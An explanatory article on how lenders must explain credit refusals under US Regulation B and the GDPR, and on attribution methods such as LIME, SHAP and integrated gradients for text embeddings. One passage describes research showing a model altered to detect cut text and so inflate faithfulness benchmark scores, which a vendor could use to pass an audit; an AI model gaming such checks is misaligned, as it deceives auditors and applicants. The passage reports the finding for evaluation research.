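The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Its official interpretation of the notice rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In some ways this requires less than EU law does. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable, though "too short a period of residence" would be more helpful. The lender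 must disclose a true reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The comment allows various ways of choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The numbers in this table are invented, and more points are better.

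| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 42 | 12 |
| Debt ratio | 22 | 30 | 8 | 32 | 10 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 17 | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Loan-purpose text | 10 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 11 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name the text and the debt ratio under one method, and income and the text under the other. Regulation B allows either list, so the choice of reasons can be somewhat arbitrary. But the lender cannot omit the text, even if it is hard to explain, because the CFPB comment forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. A notice that mentioned only income and the debt ratio would break that rule.

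When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If a scoring model rejects the applicant before an officer sees the file, the reasons must come from the model. If the score falls into a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. A loan officer who looks at five similar past cases, as in the search system described earlier, would have to state what in the applicant's own record led to the refusal, not just that similar applicants defaulted.

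### What regulators withdrew and what they rewrote

The CFPB once took the position, in Circular 2022-03, that a lender using a complex algorithm still owed applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could tick a reason on the agency's sample form only if that reason accurately and specifically identified why they had refused.

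In May 2025, the agency withdrew both circulars in a Federal Register (2025) notice that covered dozens of guidance documents, including one on weak protection of sensitive consumer data. It said that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, was cutting back enforcement, and saw no reason to preserve non-binding documents on which companies had relied. The agency did not find that the circulars had misread the rules on notices, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

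The legal duty did not change, because the circulars had never created it. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The likelihood that the CFPB will act against a vague notice has changed, but state authorities and other federal regulators can still enforce much of consumer finance law, and some of that law allows private lawsuits.

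In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a summary by the GAO, Congress's audit office, lists changes to the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, but not to the notice rules. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a highly critical analysis by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), confirms that the notice rules did not change.

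Regulation B now states that the Act does not cover unintended disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Under the old regulation, an applicant could challenge such a practice without proving intent to discriminate, although the lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet. The change affects text embeddings because an encoder might capture an applicant's sex from phrases about maternity leave, for instance, and a decision model trained on the embeddings might penalise applicants for it without anyone noticing. A stand-in for a protected characteristic is still unlawful if the lender designs or applies it with the intention of discriminating.

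The law firm Cooley warns lenders in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that state fair-lending laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court to strike down the new rule. The Federal Reserve also warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A phrase such as "six months off work" contains the same kind of information as an employment record.

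The old rule would do little for the cancer patient, because illness is not a protected characteristic under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act covers disability, but only for home loans and similar credit.

### Is a stored embedding personal data?

The GDPR protects information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If an embedding is personal data, the applicant can ask for access to it, and the lender must secure it and have a legal basis for keeping it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous embeddings.

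Under the EDPB guidelines, whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. The EDPB adopted the guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, so details may change in the final version. They draw heavily on *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 Court of Justice judgment about free-text comments. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected the comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court accepted that such comments could be personal data for the agency without necessarily being personal data for Deloitte.

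| Who holds the applicant's embedding | Whose ability to identify her counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lender, in her loan file | The lender's | Personal data |
| A vendor that computes it on the lender's instructions | The lender's | Personal data |
| A vendor that keeps it without her name, for its own research | The vendor's | Depends on the tests below |

The embedding is clearly personal data for the lender, which knows who the applicant is and uses the embedding to evaluate her. Information can relate to a person even if someone has to process it to reveal the link, so it doesn't matter that nobody can read the numbers by eye. The embedding is also personal data for a vendor that works on the lender's instructions, since otherwise companies could escape the law by outsourcing. Removing the applicant's name before sending the text does not change this. The vendor takes on the security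 and other duties of a "processor", the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on another's behalf.

It is hard to decide whether embeddings are anonymous when an independent vendor receives thousands of them without names or application numbers and keeps them to improve its encoder. The guidelines set three tests, and data that passes all three can safely be treated as anonymous.

Data passes the No Record Isolation test if no combination of values in it belongs to only one person. Almost every embedding is unique to one person, so embeddings usually fail. Two applicants who both write "car repair" get identical embeddings, but nobody else is likely to have written the cancer patient's sentence. Rounding the numbers barely helps. Even if the vendor kept only the sign of each coordinate, 768 coordinates would allow 2⁷⁶⁸ patterns, or about 10²³¹. Failing the test isn't conclusive, but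 the vendor must then examine whether the isolated record lets anyone single the patient out.

No Linkage concerns whether the data can be matched with other records about the same person. Under the guidelines, data should pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information from other contexts. The vendor's own encoder is the obvious tool for matching embeddings, because it normally turns the same text into the same list. If the applicant had posted her sentence under her own name in a patients' forum, the vendor could embed the post and find a match with a cosine similarity of 1. A reworded post would give a weaker match. Adding noise to the embeddings might prevent such matches, but the Board warns that it is hard to tell when data is noisy enough.

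No Inference requires that no one can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it could affect her rights or interests, depends on the data in question, and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the population. One way to check whether it depends on the data is to produce the data again without her record and see whether the conclusion can still be drawn. "This applicant had cancer" cannot, because without her embedding there is nothing to infer it from. Researchers have shown that software can recover much of a text from some embeddings, so the vendor cannot assume that the embedding hides the diagnosis.

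The same check can give a different result for a trained model. Suppose a bank learns from past loans that people with certain characteristics often default, and uses this to predict whether a new applicant will. Under the guidelines, that prediction is not a meaningful inference from the old data, because the applicant was never in it. The decision model's weights might therefore be anonymous even though every embedding used to train it was personal data. They would not be anonymous if someone could extract a past borrower's details from the model or, in some cases, merely establish that she was in the training data.

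An embedding counts as personal data only if identification is reasonably likely, not just theoretically possible, so the vendor could still argue that it has no realistic way to link the embedding to a name. The EDPB guidelines weaken this argument. A lack of motive is weak evidence that identification is unlikely. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition. A vendor without the necessary skills might hire someone who has them, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make such attacks cheaper. If the vendor is likely to pass the embeddings to someone who can identify the applicants, the data is personal for the vendor too.

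A dataset that mixes anonymous and personal records counts as personal data unless the holder handles the two separately, so one identifiable applicant can make the whole collection personal. The "car repair" embeddings might be harmless by themselves, but to separate them the vendor would have to find every revealing text, which is difficult if it has kept only embeddings. Treating the whole collection as personal data is safer.

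The lender gains little by showing that the vendor could never identify the applicant. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court assessed the duty to tell people who the recipients of their data will be from the point of view of the agency that collected the comments, at the time it collected them. The lender must likewise tell the applicant that a vendor will receive data derived from her text.

### Four explanations of one refusal

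Suppose the lender's system automatically refuses the invented applicant, and her text is one of the principal reasons. The lender could send her any of these explanations. All the figures and findings in them are invented.

| Type | What she reads |
|---|---|
| Coordinate list | "Coordinate 1: +1.2. Coordinate 2: −0.8." |
| Text as a whole | "Your text." |
| Word list | "Months, off, card, cancer." |
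| Sentence of reasons | "You mentioned six months off work. Without this, we would have approved the loan." |

Like a formula, the coordinate list fails in the EU because the applicant cannot understand it. The lender has a better argument in the United States, because the coordinates are the factors the model scored and the CFPB's comment allows reasons whose relevance the applicant cannot see. But it is hard to call "coordinate 1" a specific reason when it means nothing to her, whereas she would understand "age of automobile" even without knowing why it counts.

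The CFPB's method for selecting principal reasons also gives inconsistent results when applied to embedding coordinates. In the earlier two-coordinate example, comparing the applicant with the average applicant makes coordinate 1 the principal reason before the rotation and coordinate 2 the principal reason after it, although the refusal is the same.

The explanation "your text" is true and easy to understand, but in the EU it identifies only the data the system used, not the principles it applied to them. It comes closer to being sufficient under Regulation B, because a lender may name a factor without describing its effect, and "description of loan purpose" looks a little like "length of residence". But length of residence is a single fact that the applicant can check, while her sentence about the loan's purpose contains several, and a notice that doesn't identify which of them counted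 against her is probably not specific enough.

A word list is more specific and could come close to satisfying Regulation B if the words identify a recognisable factor, as "months off work" does, and actually drove the score. But isolated words often don't identify a factor. "Card" might refer to the applicant's debt or to her plan to pay it off, and "months" could refer to many things. An EU lender would also have to explain, at minimum, how the words affected the result.

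Including "cancer" in the list also creates a legal problem. If the word is listed because it raised her estimated risk, the lender has given her written evidence that it scored her on her health. The lawful remedy is to keep the diagnosis out of the decision. The lender cannot just delete the word from the notice, because an American lender may not leave out a principal reason and an EU lender must describe what its system actually did.

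The sentence of reasons comes closest to satisfying both systems because it names one fact that she can verify or dispute and uses the kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested. A strict reader of Regulation B could still object that the decision model scored coordinates, not a "gap in work". The comment doesn't directly address this objection, because its examples come from scorecards with named factors. The lender's best reply is that a reason must relate to the scored factors and describe them accurately, and that a fact can do this if changing it reliably changes the score.

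That reply depends on evidence. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was also short and readable, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that the information the company gave CK was false. Before sending its sentence, the lender would at least have to rerun the encoder and decision model on the application without the six months off work, and confirm that the refusal becomes an approval.

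## Tracing a decision to the words in a person's text

Rerunning the system on an edited application requires no interpretation of the embedding. The lender treats the encoder and the decision model as one function that takes a text and returns a score:

score = f(text) = g(E(text), x)

E is the encoder, g is the decision model, and x stands for the applicant's ordinary features, such as income, which stay fixed. Explaining f also avoids the rotation problem. A rotation leaves f unchanged, so a method that depends only on f gives the same explanation before and after. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this property implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and argue that every attribution method should have it.

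The lender can then divide the score among words or phrases. The examples below use four versions of the invented application. The lender refuses any loan with an estimated default risk above 0.50. The risks and this threshold are also invented.

| Version of the application | Estimated default risk |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.62 |
| Without "six months off work" | 0.48 |
| Without "cancer treatment" | 0.55 |
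| Without both | 0.31 |

### LIME

LIME approximates the system with a much simpler model that only has to be accurate for texts close to the applicant's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to describe a text by the presence or absence of its words, even when the system itself uses embeddings. It works in five steps:

1. Give every word a switch, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted.
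2. Make many partial copies of the text, choosing at random how many words to keep and which ones.
3. Run each copy through the encoder and the decision model, and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the full text.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the switches, using only a few words.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how "close" is defined, even when the lender's system stays the same. Suppose the units are the two phrases and the copies are the four versions in the table. If each deletion halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.17 for "six months off work" and 0.10 for "cancer treatment". If all four versions count equally, they are 0.19 and 0.12. If the weights fall off very steeply, the coefficients approach 0.14 and 0.07, the drops from deleting each phrase alone.

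The linear model can also fit badly. With the halved weights, it predicts a risk of 0.35 for the text without either phrase, while the system gives 0.31. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the partial copies and showing it to the user. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that people should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A lender can at least repeat the procedure with fresh copies and distrust any word whose coefficient changes a lot between runs.

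### Shapley values

SHAP, described earlier for coordinates, works equally well with phrases. The lender starts from the version without either phrase, which scores 0.31, and adds the phrases back in both orders.

| Order | "six months off work" adds | "cancer treatment" adds |
|---|---|---|
| Work gap first | 0.55 − 0.31 = 0.24 | 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07 |
| Cancer first | 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14 | 0.48 − 0.31 = 0.17 |
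| Average (Shapley value) | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The shares add up to 0.31, the difference between the score for the full text (0.62) and the score without either phrase (0.31). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, uses results from game theory to show that only one way of dividing a score satisfies a set of desirable properties. But the shares also depend on whether the lender divides the text into words or phrases, and on what it puts in place of a missing one.

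A Shapley value also differs from the effect of deleting a phrase. Subtracting 0.19 from 0.62 suggests that the applicant would have scored 0.43 without the work gap, but the system gives 0.48. If the cut-off were 0.45, a notice based on the Shapley value would wrongly imply that she would have got the loan without the gap. The discrepancy arises because the two phrases are partly redundant. Deleting them separately lowers the risk by 0.14 and 0.07, but deleting both lowers it by 0.31, and the Shapley calculation splits the extra 0.10 equally between them.

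The 0.12 for "cancer treatment" is evidence that the diagnosis counted against her, which should worry the lender for the legal reasons given earlier.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the length of the text. The application's sixteen words give 65,536 possible combinations, and each additional word doubles that number. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes approximations that take less computation, including sampling some of the combinations and KernelSHAP, a weighted linear regression that resembles LIME.

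### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, doesn't delete words. It starts from a blank input in which every token's first list of numbers contains only zeros, and moves towards the real text in small, equal steps. At each step, software computes the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each input number changes. The share of input number i is

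shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for i along the path)

where x is the real input and x′ the blank one. Adding up the shares of all the numbers in a token's list gives the token's share, and adding the shares of the two pieces of "Consolidating" gives the word's.

The path matters because the gradient at the real text alone can be misleading. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, even though the input raised the score by 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives the correct share of 1.

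The shares should add up to the difference between the scores of the real and blank inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far off. Calculating the shares for a more complex network that translates sentences took 100 to 1,000 steps.

The all-zero input isn't a text that anyone could write. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words lists of numbers close to zero, so zero is a natural limit for a word that carries no information. They also advise choosing a blank input that the model scores close to zero. A credit model may well assign a substantial risk to a blank application, and the shares then explain only how the applicant's score differs from the blank's.

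The method needs gradients through the whole system. A decision-tree model, the usual choice at the banks described earlier, doesn't provide useful gradients because its output is constant except where it jumps. A lender that sends texts to a vendor and receives only embeddings can't compute the encoder's gradients either. LIME and Shapley values need only the final scores, so they work in both cases.

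The methods can disagree even when computed correctly. For example, suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the input of 1, while the Shapley method assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Opitz and colleagues advise against treating any method's output as the one true explanation, and suggest using several methods as independent pieces of evidence.

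### Testing an explanation against the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually used. Checking whether the highlighted words make sense tests only whether the explanation is plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words seemed absurd as an explanation, but they exposed a fault in the classifier. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

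*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, proposed two tests of faithfulness that use deletion:

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(highlighted words alone)

A good explanation highlights the words that drove the score, so deleting them should change the score a lot (high comprehensiveness) and keeping only them should change it little (sufficiency near zero). Deleting "six months off work" lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.48, a comprehensiveness of 0.14. If the phrase alone scores 0.57 (an invented figure), its sufficiency is 0.05. "Cancer treatment" has a comprehensiveness of 0.07. Highlighting both phrases would raise comprehensiveness to 0.31, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar length.

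Both tests feed the model texts nobody would write. Without "six months off work", the application reads "Consolidating card debt after for cancer treatment; back full time since March." The encoder may have seen few such sentences in training, and the score could drop because the grammar is broken. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection about altered images. They could not find an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from a side effect of the alterations, so they turned to mathematical criteria.

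*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily someone could exploit this weakness. Its method detects when a text has been cut and changes the model's output only then, so predictions on normal texts stay the same. On one of the *ERASER* datasets, this raised the comprehensiveness score of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, so a meaningless explanation scored about as well as LIME's. A vendor could use the same method to pass an audit.

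An auditor can make this test more demanding by writing natural alternatives to the original text. "Consolidating card debt after cancer treatment; back full time since March" omits the six months and is grammatical. Suppose it gets an invented score of 0.51. The loan would still be refused, and the notice drafted earlier, "Without this, we would have approved the loan", would be false even though the crude deletion gave 0.48. The word "back" also still implies an absence from work. To test the effect of the gap itself, the lender would have to try several natural versions that remove every hint of it. The lender would have good grounds for the notice only if all of them led to approval.

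### LIME on loan officers' notes

In the most relevant application to lending, Wu and colleagues used LIME on the small-business loans described earlier. They chose it over SHAP partly because it requires less computation. (They also object that SHAP ignores the direction of an effect, but SHAP values for an individual case do have a sign.) They took the test cases to which the model without text had given a default probability between 0.40 and 0.60, selected the 250 whose predictions improved most when they added the text, and averaged each word's influence across those 250.

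In the officers' own notes, the fifteen most influential words all lowered the predicted risk. They included "honest", "competence" and "inventory", but also "debt", "loan" and "repay". In ChatGPT's rewrites, most of the top fifteen raised the predicted risk, including "loan" and "repay". So did "his" and a phrase meaning "it means", which carry almost no information about a borrower.

Wu and colleagues suspected that context explained the reversal, so they split the texts at punctuation marks and ran LIME on whole phrases. The officers' fifteen most influential phrases, including "strong willingness" and "good impression", all lowered the predicted risk. ChatGPT's were about evenly split between raising and lowering it, and "loan" and "repay" often appeared in warnings such as "thereby affecting his ability to repay the loan". That phrase may also partly explain the influence of "his", but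 an auditor would still want to check whether the word also gives the model information about the borrower's sex.

The choice of cases probably shaped the results for the officers' notes. With so few defaulters in the test set, at least 230 of the 250 selected borrowers must have repaid. If a prediction improved by moving closer to the true outcome, the text lowered the predicted risk for nearly all of them, so it isn't surprising that the top words did too. The averages also cannot serve as reasons for an individual decision. "Debt" lowered the risk on average in the officers' notes, but it could raise the risk for an applicant whose note mentions unpaid debts. The phrases are much closer to reasons than the words, which is an argument for using phrases as the units from the start.

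### When the score compares two texts

A system that retrieves similar past cases computes its score from two texts, so an explanation that divides the score among the words of only one text is incomplete. Suppose the applicant's text is represented by the number 2 and a past borrower's by 3, and their similarity is the product, 6. If both numbers start at zero, changing only one to its actual value leaves the product at 0, so the whole 6 comes from combining them. A lender could hold the past borrower's text fixed and run LIME on the applicant's, but this would show only that "cancer treatment" made the two texts more similar, not which words in the past borrower's text it matched.

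Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients to pairs of words. (A Siamese encoder embeds both texts with the same network.) They use meaningless padding tokens as the blank input and shift all embeddings so that the blank one is zero and its similarity to any text is zero too. Then, for each text, they move from the blank to the real input in small steps and compute a Jacobian at each step. This is a table of how much every embedding coordinate changes when each input number changes. Averaging the tables over the path gives an integrated Jacobian, J. The share of input number i in text a and input number j in text b is

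Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (bⱼ − sⱼ)

where r and s are the blank inputs for the two texts. Adding up the shares within each pair of tokens gives a table with one text's tokens as rows and the other's as columns, whose entries sum to the similarity score.

The toy embeddings of the cancer patient and the Visa applicant have a dot product of 0.88. Dividing this by the product of their lengths gives their cosine similarity. If the Visa text belonged to a past borrower, the table might look like this, with invented shares and the remaining words merged into the phrases shown.

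| | "Visa balance" | "ill last year" | "returned to my job" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "card debt" | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| "cancer treatment" | 0.00 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| "back full time" | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.26 |

The two mentions of illness contribute the most to the match. A loan officer who saw this would know that the system chose the past case largely because both borrowers had been sick, and could disregard that case.

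Real tables are harder to summarise. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The deviation fell below 5 points only when at least 78% of the token pairs were included. A short list of matching words can therefore badly misrepresent an individual comparison.

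Accuracy also depends on how far back into the encoder the method goes. For their best encoder, 50 steps attributed the score to the ninth layer with an error of about 0.005. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps, and attributions to earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. Stopping at a late layer takes less computation, but by then the numbers representing each word already include information from its neighbours. According to Opitz and colleagues, the method needs two backward passes through the encoder per coordinate, or 1,536 for an embedding with 768 coordinates.

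Another drawback of the exact method for a lender is that it requires retraining the encoder with shifted embeddings and a dot product in place of cosine similarity. Retraining lowered the best encoder's score on a standard similarity benchmark from 87.6 to 85.9, and the explanation applies to the modified encoder, not the one already in use. A later approximation works on unmodified encoders, and Opitz and colleagues report that it correlates sufficiently with the exact version. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies integrated Jacobians to encoders that compare images and text. For the same kind of encoder, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) offers an alternative that also assigns shares to combinations of features, and shows an example in which a gradient-based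 method failed to identify redundant words.

### From highlighted words to a reason

Suppose an attribution method gives the word "March" a share of 0.06 in the applicant's predicted risk. That share doesn't explain why the word matters. The model might rate her as risky because she only recently returned to work, or because it learned that past applicants who named a month defaulted more often. The share would be the same in both cases, but she could sensibly respond only to the first reason.

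The lender can test whether the short time at work or the name of the month lowered the score by changing the fact and the wording separately. If the score falls when "since March" becomes "for two years" but stays the same when it becomes "for a few months", the evidence favours the short time at work. If it falls in both rewrites, the name of the month is probably responsible, and the lender has found a fault in its model that it should not hide with polite wording. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that attribution does not explain the model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

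Language models make it easy to skip this work. Given the word "March" and a refusal, a model could write, "Your recent return to work makes your future income less certain." That is a good reason for a refusal, but it may not be why this person was refused.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both at restating an explanation that another method had computed and at working one out on their own. They used 39,239 Lending Club loans with 24 named features and no text embeddings. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to predict default, then ranked each borrower's features by their contribution to the logistic regression or by their SHAP values for XGBoost.

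As translators, the language models were given the ranking and had to return it in the same order. Across 3,000 outputs, covering 500 borrowers, two credit models and three language models, the only mistake was in a feature name. Claude changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months, a difference that might well matter to a borrower. The result shows that these models can preserve a ranking. It doesn't show whether they would describe one truthfully in prose, because the task was to copy a list and the instructions forbade any explanation.

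As independent explainers, the models received the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default, but no feature ranking, and had to name the four most important features. In some runs they also received two other borrowers as examples, with the correct answers. The table gives the average share of the four named features that matched the reference ranking.

| Credit model | Language model | No examples | Two examples |
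|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average of 0.17. Without examples, half of the combinations did worse than that. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. The best combination named all four features correctly for only 13 of the 500 borrowers.

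One borrower's data and one probability don't determine which features a credit model weighted most, so newer language models would still have to guess, though they might guess better. An AI agent with permission to rerun the credit model could run deletion tests and base its explanation on the results. Geng and colleagues caution that agreement with the reference rankings doesn't make an explanation faithful or legally sufficient.

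For text, the language model would also have to turn highlighted words into facts about a person, which the copying task did not test. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that attempts something similar for developers. A language model writes an explanation from a heatmap of word attributions and a rule-based summary of the most influential words. The tool then checks whether the explanation is faithful. A lender would need an equivalent check on every notice to confirm that each stated fact appears in the application and that changing the fact changes the score as claimed.

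### What the lender has to keep

All of these methods require the original text and the exact version of the encoder, as do the auditor's checks described earlier. LIME and Shapley values involve embedding altered versions of the text, and integrated gradients starts from the original tokens. An updated encoder would give the old decision model embeddings of a kind it was never trained on.

Before explaining an old refusal, the lender should embed the stored text again and check that it reproduces both the original embedding and the original score. This requires the same encoder, tokeniser, pooling method and decision model, and the applicant's ordinary features as they were on the day of the refusal. A lender that uses a vendor's encoder therefore needs a contract that keeps old versions available for as long as applicants can ask for explanations.

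Deleting the text after scoring would protect the applicant's privacy but make these methods impossible to run later. The lender could compute the word shares at the time of the decision and store those instead, but a list containing "cancer" is itself sensitive. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that attributions can leak personal information even without the words.

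## Replacing the embedding with features people can read

When a decision model receives only embedding coordinates, attribution methods must work backwards from the model to the words. A lender can avoid part of that work by giving the model readable features instead. A readable feature is one whose meaning fits in a sentence, such as the answer to "Does the applicant report a gap in employment?"

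Suppose the lender drops the embedding, asks four yes/no questions about the invented application, and trains a logistic model on the answers. The model's weights are all invented, and it leaves out income and the other ordinary features to keep the example short.

| Question | Her answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (Intercept) | | −1.0 |
| Is the loan for consolidating debt? | Yes | +0.4 |
| Does the applicant report a gap in employment? | Yes | +0.9 |
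| Does the applicant mention illness? | Yes | +0.5 |
| Is the applicant currently employed? | Yes | −0.7 |
| Total | | 0.1 |

The logistic function turns 0.1 into a default risk of 52.5%, just over the lender's 50% limit. If the answer about the gap were no, the total would be −0.8 and the risk 31.0%. The lender can therefore tell the applicant that, under this model, it would have approved her without the gap. This calculation doesn't require an approximation such as LIME. But someone has to choose the questions, and answering them usually requires a language model.

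### Yes/no questions

In some earlier systems, experts wrote the questions. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write them. To predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories in a scanner, they had GPT-4 propose 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" Two smaller language models answered every question about each ten-word stretch of the stories, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A regression with a sparsity penalty then cut the list to 29 questions.

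The question-based features predicted brain activity 5% better than BERT embeddings and 7% worse than the best embeddings from LLaMA, a family of larger language models. For one listener, the 29 questions alone slightly outperformed an older set of 985 readable word statistics.

This method needs one call to a language model per question per text. To save computation, Benara and colleagues trained a single small network to produce all 674 answers at once. Its answers matched the originals 88.5% of the time, but the brain predictions barely changed, because each one uses the answers to many questions about many stretches of text. A lender that asks four questions about one sentence has too few answers for the errors to average out.

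Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, built a question set for texts on any subject, in a system called CQG-MBQA:

1. Embed a large collection of texts with an ordinary dense encoder and group similar texts into clusters.
2. Show a language model texts from one cluster, texts from neighbouring clusters and texts from elsewhere. Ask for questions whose answer is yes only for the first group.
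3. Test each question on fresh texts. Its quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside it.
4. Keep the best questions from each cluster and discard near-duplicates.

The questions have to be specific because of the neighbouring clusters. For example, "Does it live in water?" doesn't separate whales and dolphins from sharks and rays, but a question about echolocation does.

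The finished set has 9,614 questions. Sun and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. They instead trained a small network for each question to predict the answer from a dense embedding of the text, which cut the cost to about $41 and reproduced 96% of the language model's answers. However, this makes the answers harder to explain, because each one is predicted from embedding coordinates that people can't read.

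A lender can avoid that trade. At the same rates, asking 20 questions about each of 10,000 short applications would cost less than a dollar with GPT-4o-mini, or about $17 with the larger GPT-4o.

Thousands of questions are also hard to read. When Sun and colleagues compared pairs of texts, the two texts shared a yes answer on 449 questions on average, so a full explanation of their similarity would list 449 questions. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, address this by splitting clusters repeatedly and writing questions at four levels, from 213 broad questions through 861 and 3,462 to 13,914 specific ones. They link each specific question to a broader one, ideally so that a yes to the first implies a yes to the second, and show the reader the broader one.

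That makes the explanation shorter but can make it less faithful. In one of their examples, a question about "health or medical conditions" becomes one about "physical or anatomical concepts". The reader sees only the second question, although the similarity score used the first. For many pairs of levels, an automatic check found that just over two thirds of the specific questions implied their broader counterparts, so nearly a third may not. A lender that wants broad reasons would do better to train its decision model on the broad questions from the start. Oda and colleagues also found that, for a fixed small number of questions, broad ones did at least as well as specific ones in their similarity tests.

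### Similarity to anchor texts

Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, replace questions with example texts, called anchors. They pick 200 or 500 anchors from about 6.8 million sentences by farthest point sampling, which keeps adding texts far from those already chosen. Each number in the new embedding is the cosine similarity between the person's text and one anchor. This needs only an existing encoder and a few hundred similarity calculations per text, with no language model to write or answer questions.

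In an invented example, one anchor reads "Borrowing again after a long stay in hospital", and the applicant's text has a similarity of 0.71 to it. The match could come from the borrowing, the illness or the time away, and the lender would need something like the pairwise attributions described earlier to find out which. Wang and colleagues concede that relatedness to an anchor is less direct than an answer to a question. They tried to sharpen it with four encoders, trained separately on grammar, meaning, sentiment and inference. This version averaged 61.4 on three similarity benchmarks, against about 81 for the ordinary version with 500 anchors.

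### Fields extracted from clinical notes

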